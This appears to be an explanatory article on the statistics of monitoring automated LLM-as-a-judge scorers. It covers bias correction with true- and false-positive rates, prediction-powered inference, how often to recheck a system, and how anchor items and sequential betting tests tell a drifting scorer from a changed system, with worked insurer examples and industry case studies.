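An automated scorer can go through every output, which removes nearly all the sampling error, but its own mistakes then distort the result. Let $\theta$ be the true share of defective outputs, and write TPR and FPR for the scorer's true- and false-positive rates. Its flags are the defects it catches plus its false alarms on sound outputs, so

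$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR} \times \theta + \text{FPR} \times (1-\theta) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta.$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a scorer flags 8% of outputs and has a true-positive rate of 0.60. If its false-positive rate is 0.03, the true rate is 0.05/0.57, or 8.8%. If its false-positive rate is 0.06, the true rate is 0.02/0.54, or 3.7%. Here are both cases for 1,000 outputs.

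| False-positive rate | Real defects | Defects flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 88 | 53 | 27 | 80 |
| 0.06 | 37 | 22 | 58 | 80 |

The dashboard shows 80 flags in both cases, yet one system has more than twice as many defects as the other. A three-point difference in the false-positive rate changes the estimated defect rate by five points because more than 90% of the outputs are sound, and any of them could be falsely flagged. An error in the true-positive rate has less effect. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.03, raising the true-positive rate from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers the estimate only from 8.8% to 7.5%.

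Small validation sets are often not enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 3% from one of 6%. If the scorer flags four of 100 sound outputs, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Measuring it to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,650 sound outputs. Many teams focus on collecting defects, which they need to measure the true-positive rate. But when defects are rare, the precision of the corrected figure usually depends more on how many sound outputs they labelled.

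### Net detection rate

The multiplier in the first equation, TPR − FPR, is the net detection rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is negative if a scorer flags sound outputs more often than defective ones. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) uses it as the main measure of how well an automated scorer works on business chatbots at Meta.

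The net detection rate is also the share of a real change that appears in the raw score. With a rate of 0.54, a fall in defects from 10% to 6% appears as a fall of only 2.2 points. Correcting the score restores the missing part but also magnifies the random error. The variance of the corrected estimate is inversely related to the square of the net detection rate, so halving the rate roughly quadruples the variance.

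Unlike precision, which is the share of flags that are right, the net detection rate doesn't change merely because defects become rarer. But two scorers with the same net detection rate can flag very different shares of outputs, which matters to reviewers. A scorer that flags 60% of defective outputs and 6% of sound ones has a net detection rate of 0.54, and so does one that flags 94% and 40%. If 5% of outputs are defective, the first flags about 9% of all outputs and the second about 43%. A report should therefore give both rates as well as their difference. Luo and Gao advise measuring the rates again after a change to the product, its traffic, the guidelines, the reference labels, or the scorer's prompt or model.

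### When the correction is worth the human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the corrected figure instead of the raw one. They also recommend a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the finite number of outputs scored and the finite number of human labels used to estimate the scorer's error rates.

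For example, a scorer that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones makes a system with 50% accuracy look 60% accurate and one with 90% accuracy look 84% accurate. Its raw score overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%. In simulations with 1,000 automated verdicts and 200 human labels, intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values. Intervals corrected for the scorer's errors contained it about 95% of the time.

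Another test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and human votes on 10% of them were used to estimate its error rates. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. Its intervals contained the human result in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

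In one unusually favourable case, Lee and colleagues say about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The scorer in that case passes 30% of the answers, which is exactly what its false passes alone would produce, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same scorer passed 50% of answers, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 900.

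How the labels are split between correct and incorrect answers also matters. One suggested approach is to first label a pilot set of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then use the results to decide how many more of each to label. When the scorer passes most answers, this usually means labelling more correct ones.

People could instead estimate the error rate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that correcting the automated scorer's results gives a more precise estimate only if the scorer is accurate enough, and that the correction helps most when about half the outputs are correct. Even then, a scorer that is equally accurate on correct and defective outputs has to be right on more than about 85% of them. When only 5% of outputs are defective, it has to be right on more than about 96%.

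Few scorers are that good. Suppose 5% of outputs are defective and the insurer uses the scorer with a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.06. For the same precision, measuring those rates and correcting the score would take nearly five times as many human labels as having people judge a random sample. The correction is more attractive when the insurer can label a set once and reuse the error rates for many weeks, since a human-only estimate needs new labels each time.

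### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines automated scores for every output with a small human-labelled sample, and it doesn't require separate estimates of the true- and false-positive rates. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 claims.

1. The automated scorer checks all 10,000 and flags 800, or 8%.
2. The insurer draws 500 of them at random, and reviewers judge those without seeing the scorer's verdicts.
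3. In the 500, the scorer has flagged 45 (9%) and the reviewers find 30 errors (6%). The scorer is therefore three points too high on this sample.
4. The insurer subtracts three points from the overall 8% and estimates the error rate at 5%.

The reviewers' labels alone would have given a figure of 6%. The estimate is lower because the sample happened to contain more flagged claims than usual (9% rather than 8%), and so probably more errors. If the scorer flagged 28 of the 30 errors, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone.

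With a worse scorer, this simple version does more harm than good. If the 45 flags included only 18 of the 30 errors, the estimate would still be 5%, but the margin would grow to about 2.4 points. A refinement called PPI++ solves this by deciding how much weight the automated scores deserve. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{scorer's rate overall} - \text{scorer's rate in sample}).$$

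Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 ignores the scorer. The best $\lambda$ for the weak scorer is about 0.37, so the estimate becomes 6% + 0.37 × (8% − 9%), or 5.6%, with a margin of about 1.9 points. The gain over human review alone is small, but a poor scorer no longer makes the estimate worse than human review alone would.

The labelled sample has to come from the same batch as the claims under study. Suppose the insurer collects labels in spring, when 5% of claims are wrong, and a storm later doubles the rate to 10%. With a net detection rate of 0.54, the share of flagged claims rises by only 2.7 points. The simple version subtracts the spring bias and gives 7.7%. The older correction would give 10%, provided the scorer's error rates had not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction for this reason, and their simulations show the same pattern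 when the labelled set is easier or harder than the outputs under test.

### Reusing old error rates

That advantage disappears if the scorer's error rates depend on which system it is judging. Fiedler tested this on answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. Two automated scorers were poor at judging Gemma's answers, with net detection rates of 0.09 and 0.18, but better at judging Qwen's, with rates of 0.38 and 0.53.

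When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one scorer and 22 points behind with the other, and neither confidence interval included zero. Gemma was actually five points ahead. The raw scores had also put it behind, but by about 12 points, so the correction increased the error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points.

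Checking whether a scorer's error rates differed between models did not prevent every mistake. In mathematics, each scorer's net detection rates on the two models were close enough for chance to explain the difference, and the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Applying the same correction to both models still put Gemma nine points behind with one scorer and six points behind with the other.

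The insurer can reasonably reuse the scorer's error rates from one week to the next if the same classifier is handling similar claims. Reusing them is risky when managers are comparing a new classifier with the old one, because the scorer may detect a larger or smaller share of the new one's mistakes. The managers should have reviewers label a random sample from each version. Fiedler would also have them report the scorer's error rates on each version with confidence intervals, and make a weaker claim if the scorer's net detection rate is low on either version.

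## Deciding when to check again

The insurer's finding that answers marked "90% sure" are right 78% of the time may be out of date within months. The insurer can check again on fixed dates, after any event that might have changed the system, or when a measurement crosses a set limit.

### What each schedule misses

Checks on fixed dates catch changes that nobody noticed or recorded, because they go ahead whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Their weakness is delay. With quarterly checks, a fault that starts at a random time runs for six and a half weeks on average before anyone draws the next sample, and continues while reviewers work through that sample.

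Checking after events focuses effort on the times when calibration is most likely to have changed, such as after a new model, prompt or policy is introduced or a new group of users arrives. A team usually knows about these events in advance and can have reviewers ready. But it can miss others, because a supplier can update a model without changing its name, and change logs don't record outside events such as storms.

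An alarm can react within days because it tracks something easy to count, such as the share of claims the automated scorer flags or the number of customers who appeal. It misses any fault that doesn't change that count. Counting appeals, for example, would rarely reveal wrongful payments. Alarms also go off by chance. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce at least one false alarm in about 93% of years, unless the team uses a statistical method designed for constant monitoring.

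### How long to wait between checks

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive the best interval by balancing two costs. Frequent checks use up reviewers' time, and infrequent ones leave a firm acting on old figures. If a check costs $c$ and the firm runs one every $h$ weeks, the weekly cost is about

$$\frac{c}{h} + \frac{kqh}{2}.$$

Here $q$ is the system's drift rate, meaning the amount by which drift adds to the expected squared error of the last figure each week. The factor $k$ converts squared error into money. Drift has added nothing on the day of a check and $qh$ by the end of the interval, so the average is $qh/2$. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

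$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{kq}}.$$

Suppose a check costs the insurer $1,000 and the classifier's accuracy typically moves up or down by two percentage points in a week, so $q$ is 4 squared points. Suppose also that an accuracy figure costs the insurer $80 a week when it is off by two points and $320 a week when it is off by four, so $k$ is $20 per squared point. Then $kq$ is $80, and the best interval is $\sqrt{2000/80}$, or five weeks.

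| Weeks between checks | Cost of checking, per week | Cost of old figures, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $40 | $1,040 |
| 5 | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 10 | $100 | $400 | $500 |

The insurer doesn't need to know these inputs precisely. Waiting twice or half as long as the ideal raises the cost by only a quarter. Because the ideal wait depends on the square root of the drift rate, the insurer would have to misjudge that rate by a factor of four to be that far off.

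The formula leaves out the sampling error that remains just after a check. Zhang and Esposito's justification is that this error is small compared with the drift that builds up before the next check. Their fuller version adds $kP_0$ to the weekly cost, where

$$P_0 = \frac{\sqrt{(qh)^2 + 4qhR} - qh}{2}$$

and $R$ is the sampling variance of one check. If the insurer's $1,000 pays for 100 claims at $10 each, $R$ is about 17 squared points, compared with 20 from five weeks of drift. The condition clearly fails, yet the answer hardly changes. The best interval becomes just over four weeks, and waiting five costs about $4 a week more. The lowest total does rise, from $400 to about $617, because the figure is imprecise even on the day of the check.

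The formula's more important assumptions are that the cost of an error grows with the square of its size and that the firm can act on each result immediately and without limit. Zhang and Esposito call the formula a monitoring rule and do not claim that it solves the firm's whole problem. They also prove that a check has no value if nobody can change anything in response.

The value of a check depends on how much the team can repair. Suppose a team suspects two faults, and exactly one is real. The real fault would cost $10,000 if left unrepaired, and each repair costs $1,000. A team with time for only one repair has to guess, and gains $4,000 on average. If a check identifies the real fault, the team gains $9,000, so the check is worth $5,000. A team with time for both repairs would gain $8,000 without the check, so the check is worth only $1,000 to them.

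### Estimating how fast a system drifts

The insurer could estimate $q$ from its own past checks. On average, the squared difference between two successive results is $qh + 2R$, with $R$ counted twice because both results contain sampling error. With the numbers above, that is 54 squared points, 20 from drift and 34 from sampling error. Even after ten checks, the estimate of $q$ could easily be zero or twice the true value.

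Zhang and Esposito had larger batches. They studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Micro1's event page *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026) lists Esposito as the firm's chief economist. The working paper includes no author affiliations or disclosure statement, and its data come from micro1's own records. It does report unflattering results, including a rise in serious failures after a software release in April.

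Three reviewers scored 2,611 interviews from late March to late August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They used a checklist covering nine areas, including delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. They also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the video.

Reviewer A did all the scoring until 21 May, when reviewer B took over about half of each batch. In the batches they shared, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between interviews.) If B scores half a batch, the average therefore falls by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent hasn't changed. The agent improved by about the same amount over the summer, so the plain averages stayed almost flat.

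Zhang and Esposito could separate the two effects because reviewers A and B scored different interviews from the same batches, so a change in the agent could not explain the gap between their scores. Zhang and Esposito estimated that gap, used it to put every batch on A's scale, and recalculated the trend. The unadjusted averages rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, and the adjusted averages rose by 0.102. A's scores alone, which needed no adjustment, rose by 0.124. After Zhang and Esposito smoothed out random variation between batches, the total improvement from March to August was 0.53 standard deviations.

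The adjustment works only if interviews went to A and B without regard to difficulty. It also treats B's severity as constant, though the gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. No single correction suits the whole checklist, because B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations below A's on delays but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and B flagged fewer critical failures than A. If both reviewers had become more lenient, the agent would have appeared to improve.

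The mix of candidates also changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and fewer applicants came through referrals over the summer. Complaints offer some independent support, since tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

To estimate drift, Zhang and Esposito excluded the changes that coincided with the three software releases. The agent's score still moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week. At that rate, the uncertainty after about five weeks without a check would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around a release. The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks.

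Even that range assumes steady drift, but most of the change in the score came in a few steps. One step in late May didn't coincide with any release, and when Zhang and Esposito excluded it too, the estimated drift fell to zero. The interval formula still holds if steps come at random and in either direction, because the expected squared error still grows in proportion to time. But one unexplained step in five months is very little evidence of how often such steps occur.

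The five weeks are also not a recommended interval, because a recommendation would depend on costs that Zhang and Esposito did not have. They do report that reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight, including pay for scoring 910 interviews with test versions. If a check costs $3,600, the formula gives a fortnightly interval only if $kq$ is about $1,800.

The same study shows that the other schedules can miss large changes. The largest jump, of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release. A firm that checked only after releases would not have looked again until mid-July. The cause could have been an unlogged change, a silent update by the supplier, a delayed effect of the April release or a different mix of candidates.

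An alarm based on the checklist would have failed in another case, when the reviewers' overall impression of a test version of the agent fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the nine checklist scores barely changed. The reviewers had evidently noticed something the checklist didn't cover. Complaints also could not have given warning of the rise in critical failures after the April release, because micro1 had no consistent record of complaints until 4 May. The critical failure rate peaked at 6.3% around 9 May.

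More frequent checks might not have helped micro1 much. Reviewers took about a week to finish half a batch. Results arrived every two weeks, but engineers changed the live agent only three times in five months.

### How bad a result should set off an alarm

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly check at Netflix. A model writes short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title, and automated scorers reject the bad ones. In trials, the model wrote hundreds of thousands of these texts a week.

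Each week people review about 300 texts. The sample includes texts that passed at the first attempt, those that passed after revision and those that the system dropped, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three raters judge each text, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. The team then compares the automated scorer and each rater with the majority on three measures: how many bad texts they catch, how many good ones they pass and how often they reject a bad text for the right reason.

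The team gets an alert if the scorer falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, with the standard deviation calculated from the raters' own results. The scorer's rubric is then retuned, and a person reviews the new version before it goes live. Kong and colleagues chose a moving limit so that the scorer would not be penalised in weeks when people also found the texts hard to judge.

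The drawback is that inconsistent raters lower the limit. Here are two invented trios, with the share of bad texts that each rater catches.

| Raters | Share caught | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest pass for the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 92%, 94%, 96% | 94% | 2 points | 90% |
| Inconsistent | 80%, 90%, 100% | 90% | 10 points | 70% |

A scorer that catches 75% of bad texts triggers an alert with the consistent raters but passes with the inconsistent ones. The average rater in the inconsistent trio is only four points worse, but the limit is 20 points lower.

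The rule cannot distinguish a difficult week from a careless rater. A difficult week may not widen the spread at all, because the raters could all get worse by the same amount. A standard deviation calculated from only three people can also easily be as low as a sixth of its long-run value or nearly twice as high, so the limit could move a lot from week to week even if the scorer and the raters stayed the same.

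The rule is also harder to pass because each rater's own verdict counts towards the majority, which gives the raters an advantage over the scorer. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, each agrees with the majority on 91% of texts, while an equally accurate scorer agrees with it on only 88%. A fairer test would compare each rater with the majority of the other raters.

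Netflix could keep the moving limit and add a fixed minimum, such as catching 85% of bad texts. It could also repeat the ratings whenever the spread between raters is unusually wide.

The scorers stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the retuning process has still never run on the live service. Kong and colleagues give no weekly figures for the scorers or the raters, so the result could mean either that the scorers were stable or that the limit was too easy to meet.

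The raters found problems that the alert could have missed. Some verdicts depended on how confidently a text was phrased. Some texts compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures, and others met every required criterion yet read oddly. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and retune the scorers to match, even without an alert.

### Checking only at new versions

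Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, checks the automated scorers for its recommendation system at each major software update, according to the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025). Experts label recent outputs of the system and compare their verdicts with the scorers'. If a scorer has become substantially worse, the team trains it further on the new labels. The paper doesn't give the sample size or define "substantially worse".

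Its results show why that limit matters. One scorer, which judges the system's summaries of a user's interests, agreed with people 68% of the time before training on human labels and 77% afterwards. The paper's other figures imply that the untrained scorer flagged only about 12% of the unacceptable summaries and the trained one about 61%, although false flags on sound summaries also rose, from 2% to 14%. If the trained scorer deteriorated to its original state, agreement would fall by only nine points, but the scorer would miss four-fifths of the errors it now catches.

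Checking scorers only at software updates could leave an unreliable one undetected for months. The *RecGPT Technical Report* attributes the ageing of scorers to new shopping habits, new products and revised business standards, none of which has to coincide with an update.

A major version is still a good time to check, because the scorer may change. Taobao's next version replaced a single scoring model with several that each assess one aspect of an output. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares both scorers with human labels, and the new one was more accurate in most tests. For predicted product tags, the gains were only 0.10 to 0.38 percentage points.

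### Whether a faster alarm helps

Kleinkop and colleagues compared a preset schedule with alarms for deciding when to revise an automated scorer's prompt. They used shopping-chatbot conversations in which the mix of replies changed abruptly after item 214. The preset schedule revised the prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the first revision after the change came 51 items later. The alarms started a revision when the scorer's average error over the last 20 or 50 items reached 0.4 or 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

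They tried this with two methods of revision. In GEPA, a language model studies past errors and rewrites the prompt. Rubric synthesis rewrites only the scoring rubric. The table gives the median error over the whole stream, and lower is better.

| When the prompt was revised | GEPA | Rubric synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 items, error of 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 20 items, error of 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
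| Last 50 items, error of 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Last 50 items, error of 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Preset schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The most sensitive alarm did best with both methods, and seven of the eight alarm settings matched or beat the preset schedule. The alarm's advantage with GEPA may be smaller than it looks, because another table in the paper gives 0.55 for what appears to be the same preset run. Each figure comes from only three streams.

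The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of good timing. Under the preset schedule, the median error just before the change was 0.37 with rubric synthesis and 0.39 with GEPA, so even a slight deterioration would trigger an alarm set at 0.4. The alarm did start the most revisions, so some of its advantage may come from revising more often. A preset schedule with the same number of revisions would have tested this. The alarm also relied on immediate human marks, which the insurer lacks.

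Revising soon after a change can make a scorer worse. In another set of streams, the error with rubric synthesis was 0.36 before the change and 1.10 just after it. After the next scheduled revision, it rose to 1.33, about twice the error of the original, unrevised prompt. By the end, it had fallen to 0.44.

The choice of test cases is a likely reason, though Kleinkop and colleagues do not establish the cause. Under their default settings, the revision at item 265 drew on items 164 to 265, half of them from before the change. It then chose between candidate rubrics by testing them on items 96 to 163, all from before the change. The insurer could make the same mistake after a storm by refitting the classifier's confidences at once, mostly on claims from the calm months. After an alarm, people should first draw a new sample, and make a correction only when reviewers have labelled enough of the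 new cases.

### Combining the schedules

Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole, combines all three approaches. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the phases for a tool that transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise.

| Phase | Human review | Most meetings per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything, within two business days | 20 |
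| 2 | Everything, alongside an automated scorer | 50 |
| 3 | 10%, including everything flagged | 200 |
| 4 | A sample, with the automated scorer on everything | No limit |

The tool moves to the next phase only if its error rates are low enough, and the thresholds get stricter with each phase. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase. Even after full release, reviewers read every output that the scorer flags and a sample of those it rates as good, because the underlying models can change unpredictably. Inagaki explains how the policy is meant to work but gives no thresholds or error rates, so the article provides no evidence of how well it works.

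The insurer could check a random sample every five weeks as a fixed routine. It would add a check whenever it introduced a new classifier, a rewritten policy or a new type of customer, and sample weekly for the first month because nobody yet knows how fast the new arrangement drifts. If appeals or flagged claims jumped, it would take the next sample early. It would not postpone a sample after a quiet month, since neither count includes every fault. The reviewers need their own testing schedule. Meta, for instance, tests its reviewers every two weeks.

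## Telling a changed system from a changed automated scorer

If the insurer's automated scorer passes 88% of the classifier's answers in May and 83% in June, the insurer has to find out whether the classifier, the claims or the scorer changed. If it guesses wrong, it could withdraw a sound classifier or dismiss a real fault.

Updating an automated scorer can change its scores substantially. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five older language models with their successors by having them all mark the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. Two successors gave higher marks, by 45 and 125 points on average, and three gave lower ones, by 19, 71 and 133. Even within one family, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

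### What anchor items can show

The insurer could keep 200 of the classifier's old answers as anchor items. Because the answers and the reviewers' verdicts on them stay fixed, only a change in the scorer can alter its marks.

The insurer could detect such a change just by comparing the scorer's new marks with its old ones. Before accepting the new version, the insurer needs the human labels to check whether the new marks are closer to the reviewers' verdicts or further away.

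If the marks on the anchor items hold steady while the marks on new answers fall, the scorer is probably not the cause. The classifier may have become worse or the claims may have become harder, and people have to look at the new answers to tell which.

### Betting on the gap

Li's method turns this idea into a continuous check.

1. Before monitoring starts, people label the anchor items and the scorer marks them all. The average gap between its marks and the human labels becomes the baseline.
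2. After every few ordinary outputs (five in the main experiments), the current scorer marks one anchor item chosen at random.
3. A program takes the scorer's mark $y$ and the human label $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes $g = (y - h + 1)/2$. A value of 0.5 means that they agree, and a lower value means that the scorer was harsher.
4. The program multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by $1 + \lambda(q_0 - g)$. Here $q_0$ is the baseline on the same scale as $g$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet.
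5. The alarm sounds if the running total reaches a set threshold.

The running total works like the money of a gambler who bets that the scorer has become harsher. It grows when the scorer marks an item lower than the baseline suggests and shrinks when the scorer marks it higher. A second total, with the sign reversed, tests whether the scorer has become more generous. The program sets $\lambda$ for each item using only earlier items, and caps it so that the total can never fall below zero.

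Suppose a scorer marks the insurer's letters to policyholders from 0 to 4, and its marks originally matched the reviewers' on average, so $q_0$ is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\lambda$ stay at 1.6.

| Anchor item | Human label | Scorer's mark | $g$ | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.250 | 1.4 | 1.68 |
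| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 1.94 |

The scorer was too harsh on four of the six items, but a total of 1.94 is weak evidence. If every later item also came out one mark low, the total would pass 200 after 26 more items.

A threshold of 200 suits a scorer that marks five criteria when the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the scorer hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average, so the bets are fair. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with $1 and places only fair bets has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching $200. Five criteria with two directions each need ten gamblers, so the chance that any of them ever reaches $200 is at most 10/200, or 5%. For $R$ criteria and a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is $2R/\alpha$. Li's experiments used a 10% limit, which gives a threshold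 of 100 for five criteria.

A separate monitor tracks the marks on ordinary outputs and raises its own alarm when they fall. A harsher scorer also lowers those marks, and may trigger this alarm before the anchor items have produced enough evidence to trigger theirs. Li therefore waits for a set number of further outputs before attributing the fall to the system. If the anchor alarm has already gone off, or goes off within this window, Li attributes the fall to the scorer instead.

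When both alarms sound within the window, the system may also have become worse, but Li still returns "scorer" because the marks behind the system alarm are no longer reliable. The insurer would then have to recheck the scorer against human labels before deciding anything about the classifier.

### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers that people had rated on five criteria. Each run was a stream of 1,200 outputs in which something changed after the first 300, with 200 anchor items in reserve.

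In one test, Li replaced the scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as a supplier might do without notice. The new model gave slightly higher scores on most criteria, by at most 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The method identified a scorer change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 outputs. (Another table gives 97% for the same change, perhaps because it leaves out two alarms raised before the switch.) On a second dataset, of summaries, the method identified the change in 50 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in the other ten.

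The method never attributed the change to the system in this test, but it had little opportunity to, because the monitor on ordinary outputs reacts only to falling marks and the new scorer mostly gave higher ones. Li acknowledges this and ran a harder test, in which the scorer stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. It was told to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two marks when in doubt. The verdicts below are for the chatbot answers, with a waiting window of 300 outputs.

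| What really changed | No alarm | "System" | "Scorer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System only | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Scorer only | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

Li adds the 57 and the 53 to count 110 of the 120 runs with a stricter prompt as correct. But in the last row the system had also become worse, so "scorer" and "system" were both partly correct answers. The 57 out of 60 is a clearer measure of how well the method attributes a change. In the second row, the monitor on ordinary outputs missed 17 of 60 real faults in the system, and anchor items cannot catch those.

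The method attributed the change to the system less often when the waiting window was longer. It did so in 29 of the 120 runs with a window of 50 outputs, 18 with 150 and 10 with 300. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered the marks further, the counts were 5, 1 and 0. A longer window delays the response to a real fault, but the insurer handles 4,000 claims a quarter, so 300 claims take only about a week.

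Too few anchor items can make the verdicts wrong more often than right. Li also simulated a large drop in the scorer's marks, with 50 anchor items, one re-scored after every 20 outputs, and a window of 50. The monitor on ordinary outputs usually reacted first, and the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

All these runs replayed stored marks, one per item from each version of the scorer. A live scorer may mark the same item differently on two occasions, so a baseline from a single pass depends partly on chance. The insurer could reduce this problem by having the scorer mark every anchor item several times at the start.

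### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Many teams would instead run an ordinary significance test on the anchor items, at the 5% level, after each new mark. Li tried this on streams with no change, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them (67% for the summaries). In the streams with a change, the alarm went off before the change in 16 of 60 runs.

The 5% limit applies to a single test, so the risk of a false alarm grows over many tests, as with the insurer's weekly alarm. Li's streams allowed about 240 tests. If these had been independent, a false alarm would have been almost certain, but each test used mostly the same marks as the one before, which kept the rate lower.

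With the betting method, one limit covers the whole run, so a team can check the total after every item without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The method raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams. It was slower than the ordinary test, detecting the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash after a median of 498 outputs rather than 130.

Li also tried Page-Hinkley, an older change-detection method, with its threshold tuned on 60 unchanged streams. It kept false alarms on the chatbot answers to 8%, but detected the switch in only 8% of runs, so it raised an alarm no more often after a real change than without one.

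### When the supplier announces a new version

If the insurer knows when a new version will arrive, one ordinary test is enough. Both versions mark the same anchor items, and an analyst compares the two marks on each. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. The insurer should store the old version's marks while it can, since Sunkavalli lost access to one of the models partway through the study.

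A comparison of averages can miss the most serious changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used 348 machine-learning research proposals whose soundness human reviewers had already judged. They set aside 48 as anchor items (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 unselected). The old and new versions of three open-weight models then scored the proposals with the same prompt. Zhang and Yang kept the model files fixed and registered their analysis plans before collecting each stage's scores. They later added two pairs of models hosted by their suppliers. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations of the scores.

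| Version change | Shift on anchor items | Shift on other proposals | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 27% |
| DeepSeek flash to pro | 0.42 more lenient | not tested | not tested |

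Some of the turnover is noise, because a model changes some of its choices even when the same version scores the same proposals twice. Turnover between the old and new versions exceeded this noise by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Someone who watched only the average would have concluded that the scorer had become more lenient, when its scores had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same model didn't have this problem when scoring computer code.

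Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 scoring calls on anchor items before the new version goes live. The audit covers three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores bunched together? | More than half the items get one score, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new version |
| Has the order of the items changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's agrees with itself on a second pass | Rescore the old items or keep the old version |
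| Has the whole scale moved? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Calibrate the scores on the anchor items |

The audit is sensible, but Zhang and Yang do not apply it consistently. The second test calls for rescoring or keeping the old version after all three open-weight changes and the GPT change, yet they treat the Qwen and GPT changes as suitable for calibration. The rule they fixed in advance for the GPT and DeepSeek trials left out the question about rankings, so those trials tested only part of the audit.

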